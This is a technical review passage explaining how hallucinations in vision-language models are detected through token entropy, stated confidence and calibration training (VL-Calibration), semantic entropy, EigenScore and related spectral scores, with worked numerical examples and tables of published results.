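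Seifi and colleagues found that entropy was much more useful at temperature 1 than at 0.1, and ran each model a second time at temperature 1 just to measure it. A one-token answer doesn't need a second run, because software that keeps the model's raw scores can compute the entropy at any temperature. In a longer answer, a token drawn at temperature 1 may differ from the original one, which changes every later distribution. The second run can therefore measure entropy for a text that the user never sees. Seifi and colleagues regard any divergence between the two texts as part of the signal. To measure the model's uncertainty about the original text instead, one could keep its tokens fixed and recompute the distribution at each position at temperature 1.

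### Wording, length and access

Entropy can be high even when a model puts most of its probability on one answer, because that probability may be split between different wordings. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of probabilities for answers to a question about the capital of France. The first is 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "Rome" and 0.1 for "London". The second has "It's Paris" in place of "Rome". The entropy is 0.94 in both cases, although the second puts 90% of the probability on the right city. With images, the alternatives might be "rabbit" and "bunny", or "horse" and "a horse". Asking for a single word reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since synonyms remain and many models have separate tokens for "horse" and "Horse".

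Long answers cause the opposite problem, because averaging can hide uncertainty about the word that matters. Suppose the model replies to the horse picture with an eight-token sentence. The animal's name has an entropy of 0.94, and each of the other seven tokens has 0.05. The average is 0.16, lower than the 0.23 of the confident one-word answer "mouse", even though the model was close to naming the wrong animal. The same can happen with a one-word answer if the software splits the word into tokens. If "stapler" becomes two tokens, the second is almost certain once the first is in place, so the average falls by nearly half.

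Li and colleagues showed that adding a full stop to every "Yes" and "No" was enough to weaken detection. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), where guessing scored about 49%. On their set of questions about absent objects that would fit the scene, the AUC-PR of average negative log-likelihood fell from 92.0% to 81.7% for a LLaVA-1.6 model built on the language model Mistral. For a version built on Vicuna, another language model, it fell from 91.8% to 54.3%, close to guessing. If the full stop had added the same negative log-likelihood to every answer, the ranking of the answers would not have changed. The drop must therefore come from the full stop's probability varying between answers for reasons that have little to do with whether they are correct.

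The maximum avoids this dilution and would be 0.94 in the eight-token sentence. But it helps only if the most uncertain token is also the one that matters. In the full-stop test, the maximum negative log-likelihood did worse than guessing, presumably because the full stop was often the less expected of the two tokens and so determined the score. Similarly, if a model gives "The" and "A" similar probabilities as the first word of a sentence, the maximum can be high for a reason unrelated to the picture. Longer answers give this more chances to happen.

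Finally, many companies don't let users see the token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues criticized ChatGPT for this in 2023, and Seifi and colleagues tested only open models because their comparison required these probabilities. Some services have returned a partial list. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, Manakul and colleagues computed entropy from the five most probable tokens, which leaves out any uncertainty among the less probable ones. They also tried using probabilities from a different, open model that processed the same text, but this detected errors noticeably less well. Much of the evidence on token entropy in vision-language models therefore comes from open models and may not apply to the closed ones that many people use.

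### Where a sharp distribution comes from

Even with full access, short answers and a sensible temperature, entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which words they belong to. A confident "mouse" therefore has an entropy of 0.23 whether the picture shows a mouse or a horse, so no entropy threshold can separate the right answer from the wrong one.

High entropy is also ambiguous. It may mean that the picture is blurred, that the question has several good answers, or that the image suggests one answer and the question another. Malinin and Gales separate some of these causes with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. If every model gives "horse" and "mouse" 50% each, the input itself is probably ambiguous. If half the models are certain of "horse" and half are certain of "mouse", the averaged probabilities are still 50% each and the entropy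 is still 0.69, but the disagreement suggests that the models lack knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues note that training several large models is often too expensive. An ensemble might also miss a language prior, because models that learned from similar text could all agree on "mouse".

The comparison between Lionel Messi and John Smith depends on familiar phrases usually having true continuations, but when the image is counterfactual, familiarity no longer indicates truth. The entropy of an answer doesn't show whether the model's confidence came from the image or the question. Finding out requires comparing the answer's distribution with another, such as the one the model produces when the image is hidden.

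## Does the confidence a model states reflect what it saw?

A user can ask a model how confident it is, even when the service returns only text. The stated figure applies to the answer's meaning rather than its wording, so a model that splits its probability between "rabbit" and "bunny" can still state 95% confidence. But the model generates that figure one token at a time, like the answer, and the question can influence both. A question that leads a model to answer "Paris" for an image of a tower in Beijing may also lead it to state high confidence.

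### Ways of asking

Researchers most often ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with a confidence. The training targets were GPT-3's success rates on each type of problem. For 952 − 55, GPT-3 answered 897 with a confidence of "61%" or, in the version that used words, "Medium". In studies of vision-language models, researchers usually skip the training and request the confidence in the prompt. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, told models to reason step by step and finish with an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

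A prompt can instead allow the model to answer "unknown". This gives only two levels of confidence but requires no threshold.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(true) in 2022 for text-only models. The model first answers a question as usual. A second prompt then includes the question and the model's answer, and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives the token "true". This probability is more informative than the reply, because the model would probably reply "true" whether the probability was 0.55 or 0.99. However, P(true), like token entropy, requires access to token probabilities.

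Asking a model to state its confidence can also fail for practical reasons. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, De Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) collected more than 3,700 answers about deliberately corrupted images from three commercial models. They had to check every answer by hand, partly because the models didn't always follow the requested format. Google's Gemini Pro Vision gave neither an answer nor a confidence score for a few badly distorted images, most likely because it misclassified them as explicit content.

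### How well the numbers match accuracy

In an early test, *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked models hard questions about 39 private photographs taken in Japan, which the models could not have seen in training. When asked how many octopuses were in a photograph of five, GPT-4V answered one, with 100% confidence. For a flock of more than a hundred birds, GPT-4V replied that an exact count wasn't feasible and gave 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 with 80% confidence. Both models were overconfident overall, though 39 pictures are too few to measure calibration precisely.

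Groot and Valdenegro-Toro also proposed a net calibration error, which subtracts confidence from accuracy and, unlike expected calibration error, keeps the sign of the difference. A model that is right half the time but whose stated confidence is 94% scores −44 points. Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, so a score near zero doesn't by itself show that a model is well calibrated.

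Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025. The table gives their results for some of the models on two tests. MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MathVision consists of mathematics problems with diagrams. Accuracy is in per cent and expected calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro calibration error | MathVision accuracy | MathVision calibration error |
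|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 4.7 | 56.0 | 11.1 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 17.4 | 52.4 | 32.7 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 24.5 | 51.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 43.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7 | 49.6 | 24.9 | 66.0 |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Most of these models were close to that, so adding the accuracy and calibration error columns gives a rough estimate of their average stated confidence. GPT-4.1's confidence seems to have stayed almost constant, at about 97% on both tests, although its accuracy was 65% on one and 43% on the other. The estimate for o3 drops from about 78% to 67% on the harder test.

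Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents the same problem as a picture or as text, such as a function drawn as a graph or written as an equation. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a calibration error of 0.8 points with text and 35.3 with pictures. It got 60.3% of the picture versions right, so its average confidence on them was probably near 96%. If the model's stated confidence reflected what it saw, it should have been lower when the model misread the graph.

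Across all of IsoBench, o3's calibration error was slightly lower with pictures (3.7 points) than with text (8.1). Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the way o3 and o4-mini reason, because OpenAI trained both to use the image while reasoning instead of relying only on text. A comparison with o1, which reasons in text, partly supports this. On MMMU-Pro, o1 was only 3 points less accurate than o3, but its calibration error was 20 points higher. However, o3 and o4-mini are the only models in the comparison that reason with images, and OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so some other difference in training could be responsible.

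The same team tried to improve calibration with a two-step prompt. The model first describes the image and states its confidence in the description, then answers the question with that first confidence score in its context. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B on IsoBench, calibration error fell from 43.1 to 36.5 points, but accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which could account for half of that drop. The model was still badly overconfident.

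Work on text-only models suggests that how confident a model sounds may be partly a matter of style, which could explain why its stated confidence doesn't always match its other signs of doubt. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to judge how doubtful each answer sounded, and found that the hidden states for confident-sounding and doubtful-sounding answers differ along a single direction. Shifting the hidden states along that direction made models hedge more or less. The amount of hedging was only loosely related to how much a model's sampled answers disagreed. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on another. The paper studied hedging words, without images, and confidence stated as a percentage may behave differently.

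### Permission to answer "unknown"

Overconfidence may also come from following instructions, since models normally give an answer when a prompt asks for one. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, asked six models to sort 1,000 photographs into ten categories, such as cat and automobile. Accuracy fell as they added more noise to the photographs. When they added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to return "unknown" for any image they couldn't confidently classify, the models declined more often as the noise increased, and they were much more accurate on the photographs they still classified. Given one very noisy photograph of a cat, Llama 3.2 11B answered "dog" with the first prompt and "unknown" with the second.

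Permission also helped with pictures that belonged to none of the ten categories. In Wang and Nalisnick's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 96.7% of these pictures (recall), and 98.2% of its rejections were correct (precision).

Results in specialised fields were erratic. One test mixed 1,000 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), half normal and half abnormal, with 500 pictures of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but these made up only 36% of its rejections, so it must also have rejected nearly 900 of the real recordings. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 99.4% of the random lines and almost none of the recordings.

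Wang and Nalisnick measured the ambiguity of 5,000 galaxy pictures by how much human annotators disagreed about each one. The models became less accurate as disagreement increased, but letting them decline to answer hardly helped. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models know too little about galaxies to recognise an ambiguous picture.

Counterfactual images pose a different problem because the picture may be clear. When a model mistakes a stapler for a microscope, no information seems to be missing, so nothing prompts it to answer "unknown". Wang and Nalisnick didn't test such images. The closest evidence comes from CounterCount, where a warning about altered images helped only a little.

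### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A model can misread a diagram, or it can read the diagram correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, object that a single confidence figure mixes these two kinds of doubt. They trained models to write a description of the image, then their reasoning, then an answer, and finally two scores from 0 to 10, one for seeing and one for reasoning. With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the overall confidence is their harmonic mean,

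confidence = 2vr / (v + r),

where v is the visual score and r the reasoning score. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. If v is 0.2 and r is 1, the result is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good outputs. The program rewards correct answers and subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between the overall confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The visual score needs a target of its own, but nobody had labelled whether the model's descriptions were accurate. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimated this with

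S = ln D − ln H.

D measures how much hiding a random 80% of the image changes the token probabilities in the description, and H is the description's average token entropy. S is therefore high when the description depends heavily on the image and the model has high confidence in its words. The researchers rescaled S to between 0 and 1 and penalised the squared difference between it and the visual score.

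This target is a reasonable substitute for labels, but it is still an uncertainty signal. If a model is shown a horse and confidently describes a donkey, S could be high. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, S separated the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones with an AUROC of 74.6%.

The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on 13 tests, most of them about mathematics or science. RLCR is an earlier training method that uses a single confidence score and the same squared penalty.

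| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| RLCR | 70.4 | 69.4 | 16.7 |
| RLCR with two scores | 70.1 | 68.2 | 16.4 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7 | 76.3 | 9.8 |

Before training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking for two scores instead of one changed almost nothing, so the improvement over RLCR came from the target for the visual score and from an adjustment that penalises poorly grounded words slightly more. Some of the fall in calibration error is due to better answers. If an overconfident model becomes 21 points more accurate while its confidence stays the same, its calibration error falls by 21 points, half of the original 42. Better accuracy does not explain the rise in AUROC as simply.

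Xiao and colleagues tested whether confidence depended on the image by removing the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, and keeping the text. The untrained model's average confidence fell from 93% to 70%, which is still fairly high for questions about diagrams it had not received. Average confidence fell from 94% to 53% for the model trained with RLCR, and from 83% to 22% for the one trained with VL-Calibration. This is good evidence that the training made confidence more sensitive to whether there is an image, but it is much easier to detect that an image is missing than that it has been misread.

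Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 answers from the trained model by hand and sorted the wrong ones with a confidence above 40% by cause. The most common cause was visual hallucination, where the model confidently described something that it had misperceived or that wasn't there. Other errors came from faulty logic, and some came from relying on prior expectations despite what the image showed, which is the kind of error that a counterfactual image provokes. In this last group, the reasoning score in particular tended to be high.

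### Changing the written reasoning

If stated confidence reflects what a model saw, it should change when the model's account of what it saw changes. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using Qwen3-VL-4B before and after VL-Calibration training. They divided each response into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. They then replaced one part, kept the image, the question and the other two parts the same, and had the model state its confidence again.

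They looked at the probabilities that the model gave to all eleven scores from 0 to 10, since the score it writes could stay at 9 while these change. To compare the probabilities P for one alternative with the probabilities Q for another, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂(Q(c)/M(c)),

where c runs over the eleven scores and M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no score in common. Suppose one description leads the model to give "9" a probability of 0.8 and "8" a probability of 0.2, and another leads it to give each 0.5. The divergence is 0.07, and the average score falls only from 8.8 to 8.5. Yang and colleagues counted any divergence of 0.1 or less as almost no change. The table shows how often this happened on four mathematics benchmarks.

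| Part replaced | Before VL-Calibration | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Confidence thus became less sensitive to the written response after training, especially to the description. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the increase for descriptions was much smaller, from 64–73% to 70–79%. Yang and colleagues also report that calibration training made confidence somewhat more sensitive for other methods, so such training doesn't always reduce sensitivity.

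These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions required the alternative descriptions and lines of reasoning to fit the image and lead to the same answer. A model should be about equally confident after reading either of two accurate descriptions. Even when the answers differ, both may be wrong, and a low score may be appropriate for each.

A second experiment avoids much of this problem by using flawed alternatives. Yang and colleagues took correct responses to questions from ten benchmarks and inserted one error into each, such as a wrong colour in the description, a wrong step in the reasoning or a wrong final answer. Averaged over the three kinds of error, this lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence by 5.9 points out of 100 before VL-Calibration and 5.3 after. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the drops were 8.4 and 6.5. Confidence therefore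 fell, as it should, but not by much, and errors in the description had the least effect.

Most of those benchmarks involve mathematics, but Yang and colleagues also used part of GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. When there was an error, the 8-billion-parameter model's confidence was 14.5 points lower before training but only 1.1 points lower after it.

There are two reasons not to expect a large drop in confidence. When the error was in the description or the reasoning, the final answer was still correct, so a model that could check the answer against the image might reasonably stay confident. The errors were also small, and another model that looked for them identified the flawed version in only 72% to 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. These reasons apply less to VL-Calibration's visual score, which barely fell when the description contained a false observation,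 even though it is supposed to rate the description.

Yang and colleagues also hid the written description and reasoning from the model when it stated its confidence, but left the answer visible. Hiding up to three quarters of the text lowered confidence modestly, but hiding all of it brought confidence back up. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model's confidence was 4.3 points lower with all the text hidden than with all of it visible. After VL-Calibration, the model's confidence was 1.2 points higher with the text hidden, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

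The models' expressions of doubt also had little effect on their confidence. After training, 57% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Yang and colleagues measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence, with the answer held fixed. About half the time, confidence moved by no more than 2 points, and it did not tend to fall.

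These results show that the written response has little influence on the stated confidence. They don't rule out a strong influence from the image, because Yang and colleagues never changed it and the model could still use it when choosing a score. Their results are compatible with the DynaMath test, in which removing the image greatly reduced VL-Calibration's confidence. The trained model's confidence may depend on how hard the problem appears from the image and the question, and very little on whether the model's own description is right.

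### Good calibration without the image

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it is right on problems of each difficulty. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions about how many legs an animal has and 100 about the colour of a fruit, and it ignores the images and always gives the prior answer. If 90 of the animal pictures and 60 of the fruit pictures are factual, it gets 90 of the leg questions and 60 of the colour questions right. If it states 90% confidence for every leg question and 60% for every colour question, its calibration error is zero.

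The model also has a respectable AUROC of 70%, counting ties as half, which is not far below the 76% that VL-Calibration achieved. Most of its right answers are about legs and most of its wrong ones are about colour, so a right answer often has higher confidence than a wrong one. But if all the pictures were replaced with counterfactual ones, the model would state the same confidences and get every answer wrong.

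Neither good calibration nor a good AUROC over a mixture of questions shows that confidence follows visual evidence. Removing the image is a better test, and VL-Calibration did well on it, but this test can't show whether confidence depends on what the image contains. Testing that requires asking the same question about a factual image and a counterfactual one. If the model still gives the answer expected from prior knowledge when the image is counterfactual, and its confidence doesn't fall, its stated confidence doesn't help detect the error.

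## How do semantic entropy and EigenScore measure disagreement among sampled answers?

A user can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, rather than asking it to rate its own confidence. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in the answers' meanings, and EigenScore measures it in the model's hidden states. Both methods are based on the assumption that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the information needed to answer the question.

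### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to solve the problem that different wordings cause for token entropy.

The model first answers the question several times, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. The temperature must be high enough for the samples to reveal alternatives, but not so high that they become much less accurate than the model's usual answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. Seifi and colleagues drew their samples at a temperature of 1, but generated the answer they were checking separately at 0.1. The score therefore applies to the question and image together rather than to any one answer, so if the samples are split between "horse" and "mouse", both answers get the same semantic entropy.

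A second model then sorts the samples into groups that share a meaning. It puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They attached the question to each answer, since "Paris" alone isn't a statement and can't entail anything. When they checked 300 answers by hand, the model's judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

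Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 judgements. In practice it takes fewer, because a program can compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Seifi and colleagues also merged identical texts without a check, and they grouped answers to multiple-choice questions by the option chosen.

The next step is to find the probability of each meaning. If s is an answer, c is a group of answers with the same meaning and x is the input, then

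p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x),

where the sum runs over the answers in the group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

SE = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the groups.

Suppose a model sees the horse eating cheese, and its samples include "horse" with a probability of 0.3, "a horse" with 0.2 and "mouse" with 0.4 (again, invented figures). The remaining 0.1 belongs to unsampled answers, so the program rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1. The entropy of the three separate answers is 1.06. Merging "horse" and "a horse" leaves probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44 and reduces the entropy to 0.69. In Kuhn and colleagues' example about the capital of France, merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" reduces the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

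Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low probabilities, so a wordy version of an answer adds little to its group's total probability. Seifi and colleagues corrected for this by using the average log-probability per token.

When a service doesn't return probabilities, semantic entropy can be estimated from the share of samples in each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this counting version for GPT-4, which did not provide probabilities at the time. If six of ten samples mean "horse" and four mean "mouse", the estimate is 0.67, close to the 0.69 above. On models where they could compute both versions, the two detected errors about equally well.

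The 2023 paper instead estimates the entropy as a plain average of −ln p(c | x) over the groups found. Kuhn and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but it counts each group once, so a rare answer has as much weight as a common one. A model that gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 would score 1.20, while a model evenly split between two meanings would score only 0.69. The weighted formula gives 0.33 and 0.69, correctly rating the even split as more uncertain. Seifi and colleagues use the weighted version.

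### Deciding what counts as the same meaning

Semantic entropy depends on grouping the answers correctly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where a model gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, even though the two answers agree for most purposes. The same could happen with a question about a picture if some sampled answers are "a dog" and others are "a small brown dog".

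Whether two answers about a picture agree can depend on what the picture shows, a difficulty that doesn't arise with text. A model asked which car is parked illegally might answer "the red one" in one sample and "the one on the left" in another. Both answers refer to the same car if the red car is the one on the left. A grouping model that receives only text can't detect this, so it would count the answers as disagreeing even when they match.

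Long answers are harder still to compare, because two paragraphs can agree on some points and differ on others, or cover different topics. To handle this, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, then split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim. The claim's score was the average over its questions. This method can locate a doubtful claim within a paragraph, but it requires the model to generate many more answers.

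### From answers to a matrix

Chen and colleagues object that turning a model's hidden states into words discards information about meaning. EigenScore therefore compares the hidden states directly, without using the words or the grouping model.

The model again generates K answers at a temperature of 0.5, with K set to ten in Chen and colleagues' main experiments. The program takes one embedding from each answer, a vector with thousands of components that is the hidden state at the answer's last token in the network's middle layer. Chen and colleagues chose the middle layer because embeddings from the earliest and last layers were much worse for detecting errors. The last token's embedding also worked better than an average over all tokens.

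The program then subtracts from each embedding the average of its own components and builds a K-by-K matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of embeddings *i* and *j*, which is the sum of the products of their matching components. The entry is large when the two embeddings point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

The eigenvalues of this matrix show how many separate directions the embeddings cover and how far they extend in each. If all ten embeddings are identical, they lie along one direction, so there is one large eigenvalue and nine zeros. If they point in ten unrelated directions, there are ten eigenvalues of similar size. EigenScore is the average of their logarithms:

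EigenScore = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ,

where λ₁ to λ_K are the eigenvalues after the program has added 0.001 to each entry on the matrix's diagonal. This addition raises every eigenvalue by 0.001. Without it, two identical answers would be enough to produce a zero eigenvalue, and the score would be minus infinity.

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by its link to differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix Σ, the differential entropy is

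½ ln det Σ + (d/2)(ln 2π + 1),

where det Σ, the determinant, is the product of the eigenvalues of Σ. The second term is constant, so the entropy depends only on the sum of the log eigenvalues. A widely scattered cloud of points has large eigenvalues and high entropy.

EigenScore is less closely linked to differential entropy than Chen and colleagues suggest. Differential entropy depends on how far the embeddings lie from their average, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change it. Such a shift can change EigenScore, because EigenScore subtracts the average of each embedding's own components rather than the average embedding across answers. Ten embeddings also can't span a space with thousands of dimensions, so a Gaussian fitted to them would have an entropy of minus infinity. The comparison explains why the logarithm of the eigenvalues is a reasonable measure of spread, but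 EigenScore doesn't estimate the differential entropy itself.

Access to hidden states may not always be useful. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), Li, Fang and their co-workers compared 16 detectors on text-only models and found that fuller access to a model's internals raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee reliable gains.

### Ten answers through both scores

A simplified example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, and that answers with the same meaning have identical embeddings while answers with different meanings have embeddings at right angles. Suppose also that every embedding has length 1 and components that average zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. EigenScore's matrix then has one non-zero eigenvalue for each meaning, equal to the number of answers with that meaning. The example uses the counting version of semantic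 entropy.

| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalues before adding 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 | 10 and nine zeros | −5.99 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 9, 1 and eight zeros | −5.31 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 | 5, 5 and eight zeros | −5.20 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 0.64 | 8, 1, 1 and seven zeros | −4.63 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 | Ten ones | 0.00 |

For the 9-to-1 split, the logarithms of the two large eigenvalues are about 2.20 and 0. Each of the eight small ones contributes ln 0.001, or −6.91. The total is −53.06, and dividing by ten gives −5.31.

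Nearly all of that total comes from the zeros. Each additional meaning replaces one zero with an eigenvalue of at least 1, which raises the score by roughly 0.7. In this example, EigenScore depends mainly on the number of distinct meanings and much less on how the answers are divided among them. Going from a 9-to-1 split to an even one more than doubles semantic entropy but raises EigenScore by only 0.10.

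Semantic entropy and EigenScore can rank questions differently. An even split between "horse" and "mouse" has a higher semantic entropy than eight answers of "horse", one "mouse" and one "donkey". EigenScore gives the second set a higher score because it contains three animals instead of two. The even split seems the more serious warning, since the model is as likely to give one answer as the other. EigenScore is also more sensitive to a single stray answer, and one is more likely to appear when more samples are drawn.

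How much an extra meaning raises EigenScore depends on the 0.001 that Chen and colleagues added to keep the calculation from breaking down. If they had added 0.1, going from the 9-to-1 split to the 8-1-1 split would raise the score by 0.23 instead of 0.68.

Real embeddings are less tidy than these. Chen and colleagues list the eigenvalues for several questions they put to LLaMA-7B, a small text-only model. Their scores are converted here from base-10 to natural logarithms. When asked which country the United States won its independence from, the model gave three versions of a right answer: "Britain", "England" and "Great Britain". Three eigenvalues were clearly above 0.001 (4.47, 0.28 and 0.04), and the score was −5.14. On another question, nine answers named one singer and one named another. Only two eigenvalues were clearly above 0.001 (4.39 and 0.31), and the score was −5.49. Three names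 for the same country produced a higher score than a real disagreement about a fact. The embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so EigenScore reduces the problem of synonyms but doesn't remove it.

### Kernel Language Entropy

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) allows degrees of similarity. It starts with a matrix of similarities between the sampled answers, called a semantic kernel, scaled so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. The eigenvalues then also add up to 1, as probabilities do, and the score is their entropy:

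−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ.

This quantity is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use to describe the uncertainty in a quantum system.

In the ten-answer example, dividing the matrix of inner products by ten makes it a suitable kernel. For the 9-to-1 split, the eigenvalues become 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros. Their von Neumann entropy is 0.33, which equals the semantic entropy, and the two also match in every other row of the table. Semantic entropy and EigenScore therefore differ in this example because their formulas treat the eigenvalues differently, not because EigenScore uses hidden states. A zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the von Neumann entropy, but it dominates the average of logarithms in EigenScore.

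Degrees of similarity matter when answers partly agree. Suppose one sample answers "1998" and another answers "1 October 1998". Semantic entropy is 0 if the program counts them as the same answer and 0.69 if it counts them as different. With a similarity of 0.5, the kernel's eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.56.

Seifi and colleagues built their version from a graph whose points are the sampled answers. The link between two answers has a weight of 2 if each entails the other, 1 if only one entails the other, and 0 if neither does. A formula called a heat kernel then calculates how similar the answers are by treating the links as paths along which heat spreads for a short time. Two answers count as similar if heat starting at one readily reaches the other, so they can be similar through links to a third answer even if no link joins them directly. The method needs no token probabilities,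 and it can reuse the samples and entailment judgements from semantic entropy.

The finer scale is most useful when the samples fall into many groups. Seifi and colleagues found that ten free-form answers about an image fell into five or six groups on average, even when the answers were short. On multiple-choice questions there were only 1.4 to 2.3 groups, and the two measures were nearly the same. Both measures depend on the same grouping model, so its mistakes affect both.

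*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) extends the idea from whole answers to individual tokens. It estimates the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, accounting for how the tokens' meanings are related, so uncertainty between "rabbit" and "bunny" should count for less than uncertainty between "rabbit" and "horse".

### LLM-Check: a spectral score for one answer

Scores based on eigenvalues, called spectral scores, can also be computed from a single answer. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) does this with a calculation similar to EigenScore's. EigenScore uses one vector for each sampled answer, whereas LLM-Check can use one vector for each token in the answer. The average log eigenvalue then measures how varied the hidden states are within that answer.

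The main advantage is speed, because the model doesn't have to generate anything extra. Sriramanan and colleagues report that their methods ran up to 45 and 450 times faster than other detectors.

Variety within an answer doesn't imply disagreement between answers, because a correct sentence can mention several unrelated things. One-word answers pose a different problem, because a matrix that covers only the answer's tokens would have one or two rows. With a single row, its only eigenvalue is the squared length of one vector, which doesn't measure variety.

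Written reasoning may also affect the two kinds of score differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) had text-only models reason step by step before answering. This made the models more accurate but their remaining errors harder to detect. Detection methods that compare several answers degraded less than those that rely on internal states. Cheng and colleagues place LLM-Check in the internal-state group and class EigenScore as a hybrid because it uses both approaches.

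### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Suppose a model sees the horse eating cheese and answers "mouse" ten times. All ten answers mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is 0. In the simplified example, EigenScore is −5.99. Both are the lowest values that ten answers can produce in that example. Ten correct answers of "mouse" for a picture of a mouse would get the same scores, so, as with token entropy, no threshold can separate the two cases.

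The same thing happened in Chen and colleagues' experiments. LLaMA-7B repeatedly named the Detroit Red Wings as the ice hockey team with the most Stanley Cups, when the right answer was the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −6.05, identical to the precision printed to the score for a question about the Holy Roman Empire that the model answered correctly every time. Both scores were well below the flagging threshold of about −4.01, so neither answer was flagged.

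EigenScore may not distinguish a right "mouse" from a wrong one, even though the hidden states depend on the image as well as the words. When all ten embeddings are identical, the score depends only on their length, not on the direction in which they point. A repeated answer could therefore have quite different hidden states for the two pictures and still get nearly the same score.

Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they can change with something as irrelevant as the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that semantic entropy doesn't cover errors a model makes consistently,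 such as those it learned from a common misconception in its training data.

They also argue that confabulations are a major part of the errors text-only models make, because semantic entropy predicted errors better than a method trained on labelled examples, which could in principle detect consistent errors too. This evidence is indirect and comes from ordinary factual questions. The proportion of consistent errors could be much higher on questions chosen because they suggest a wrong answer.

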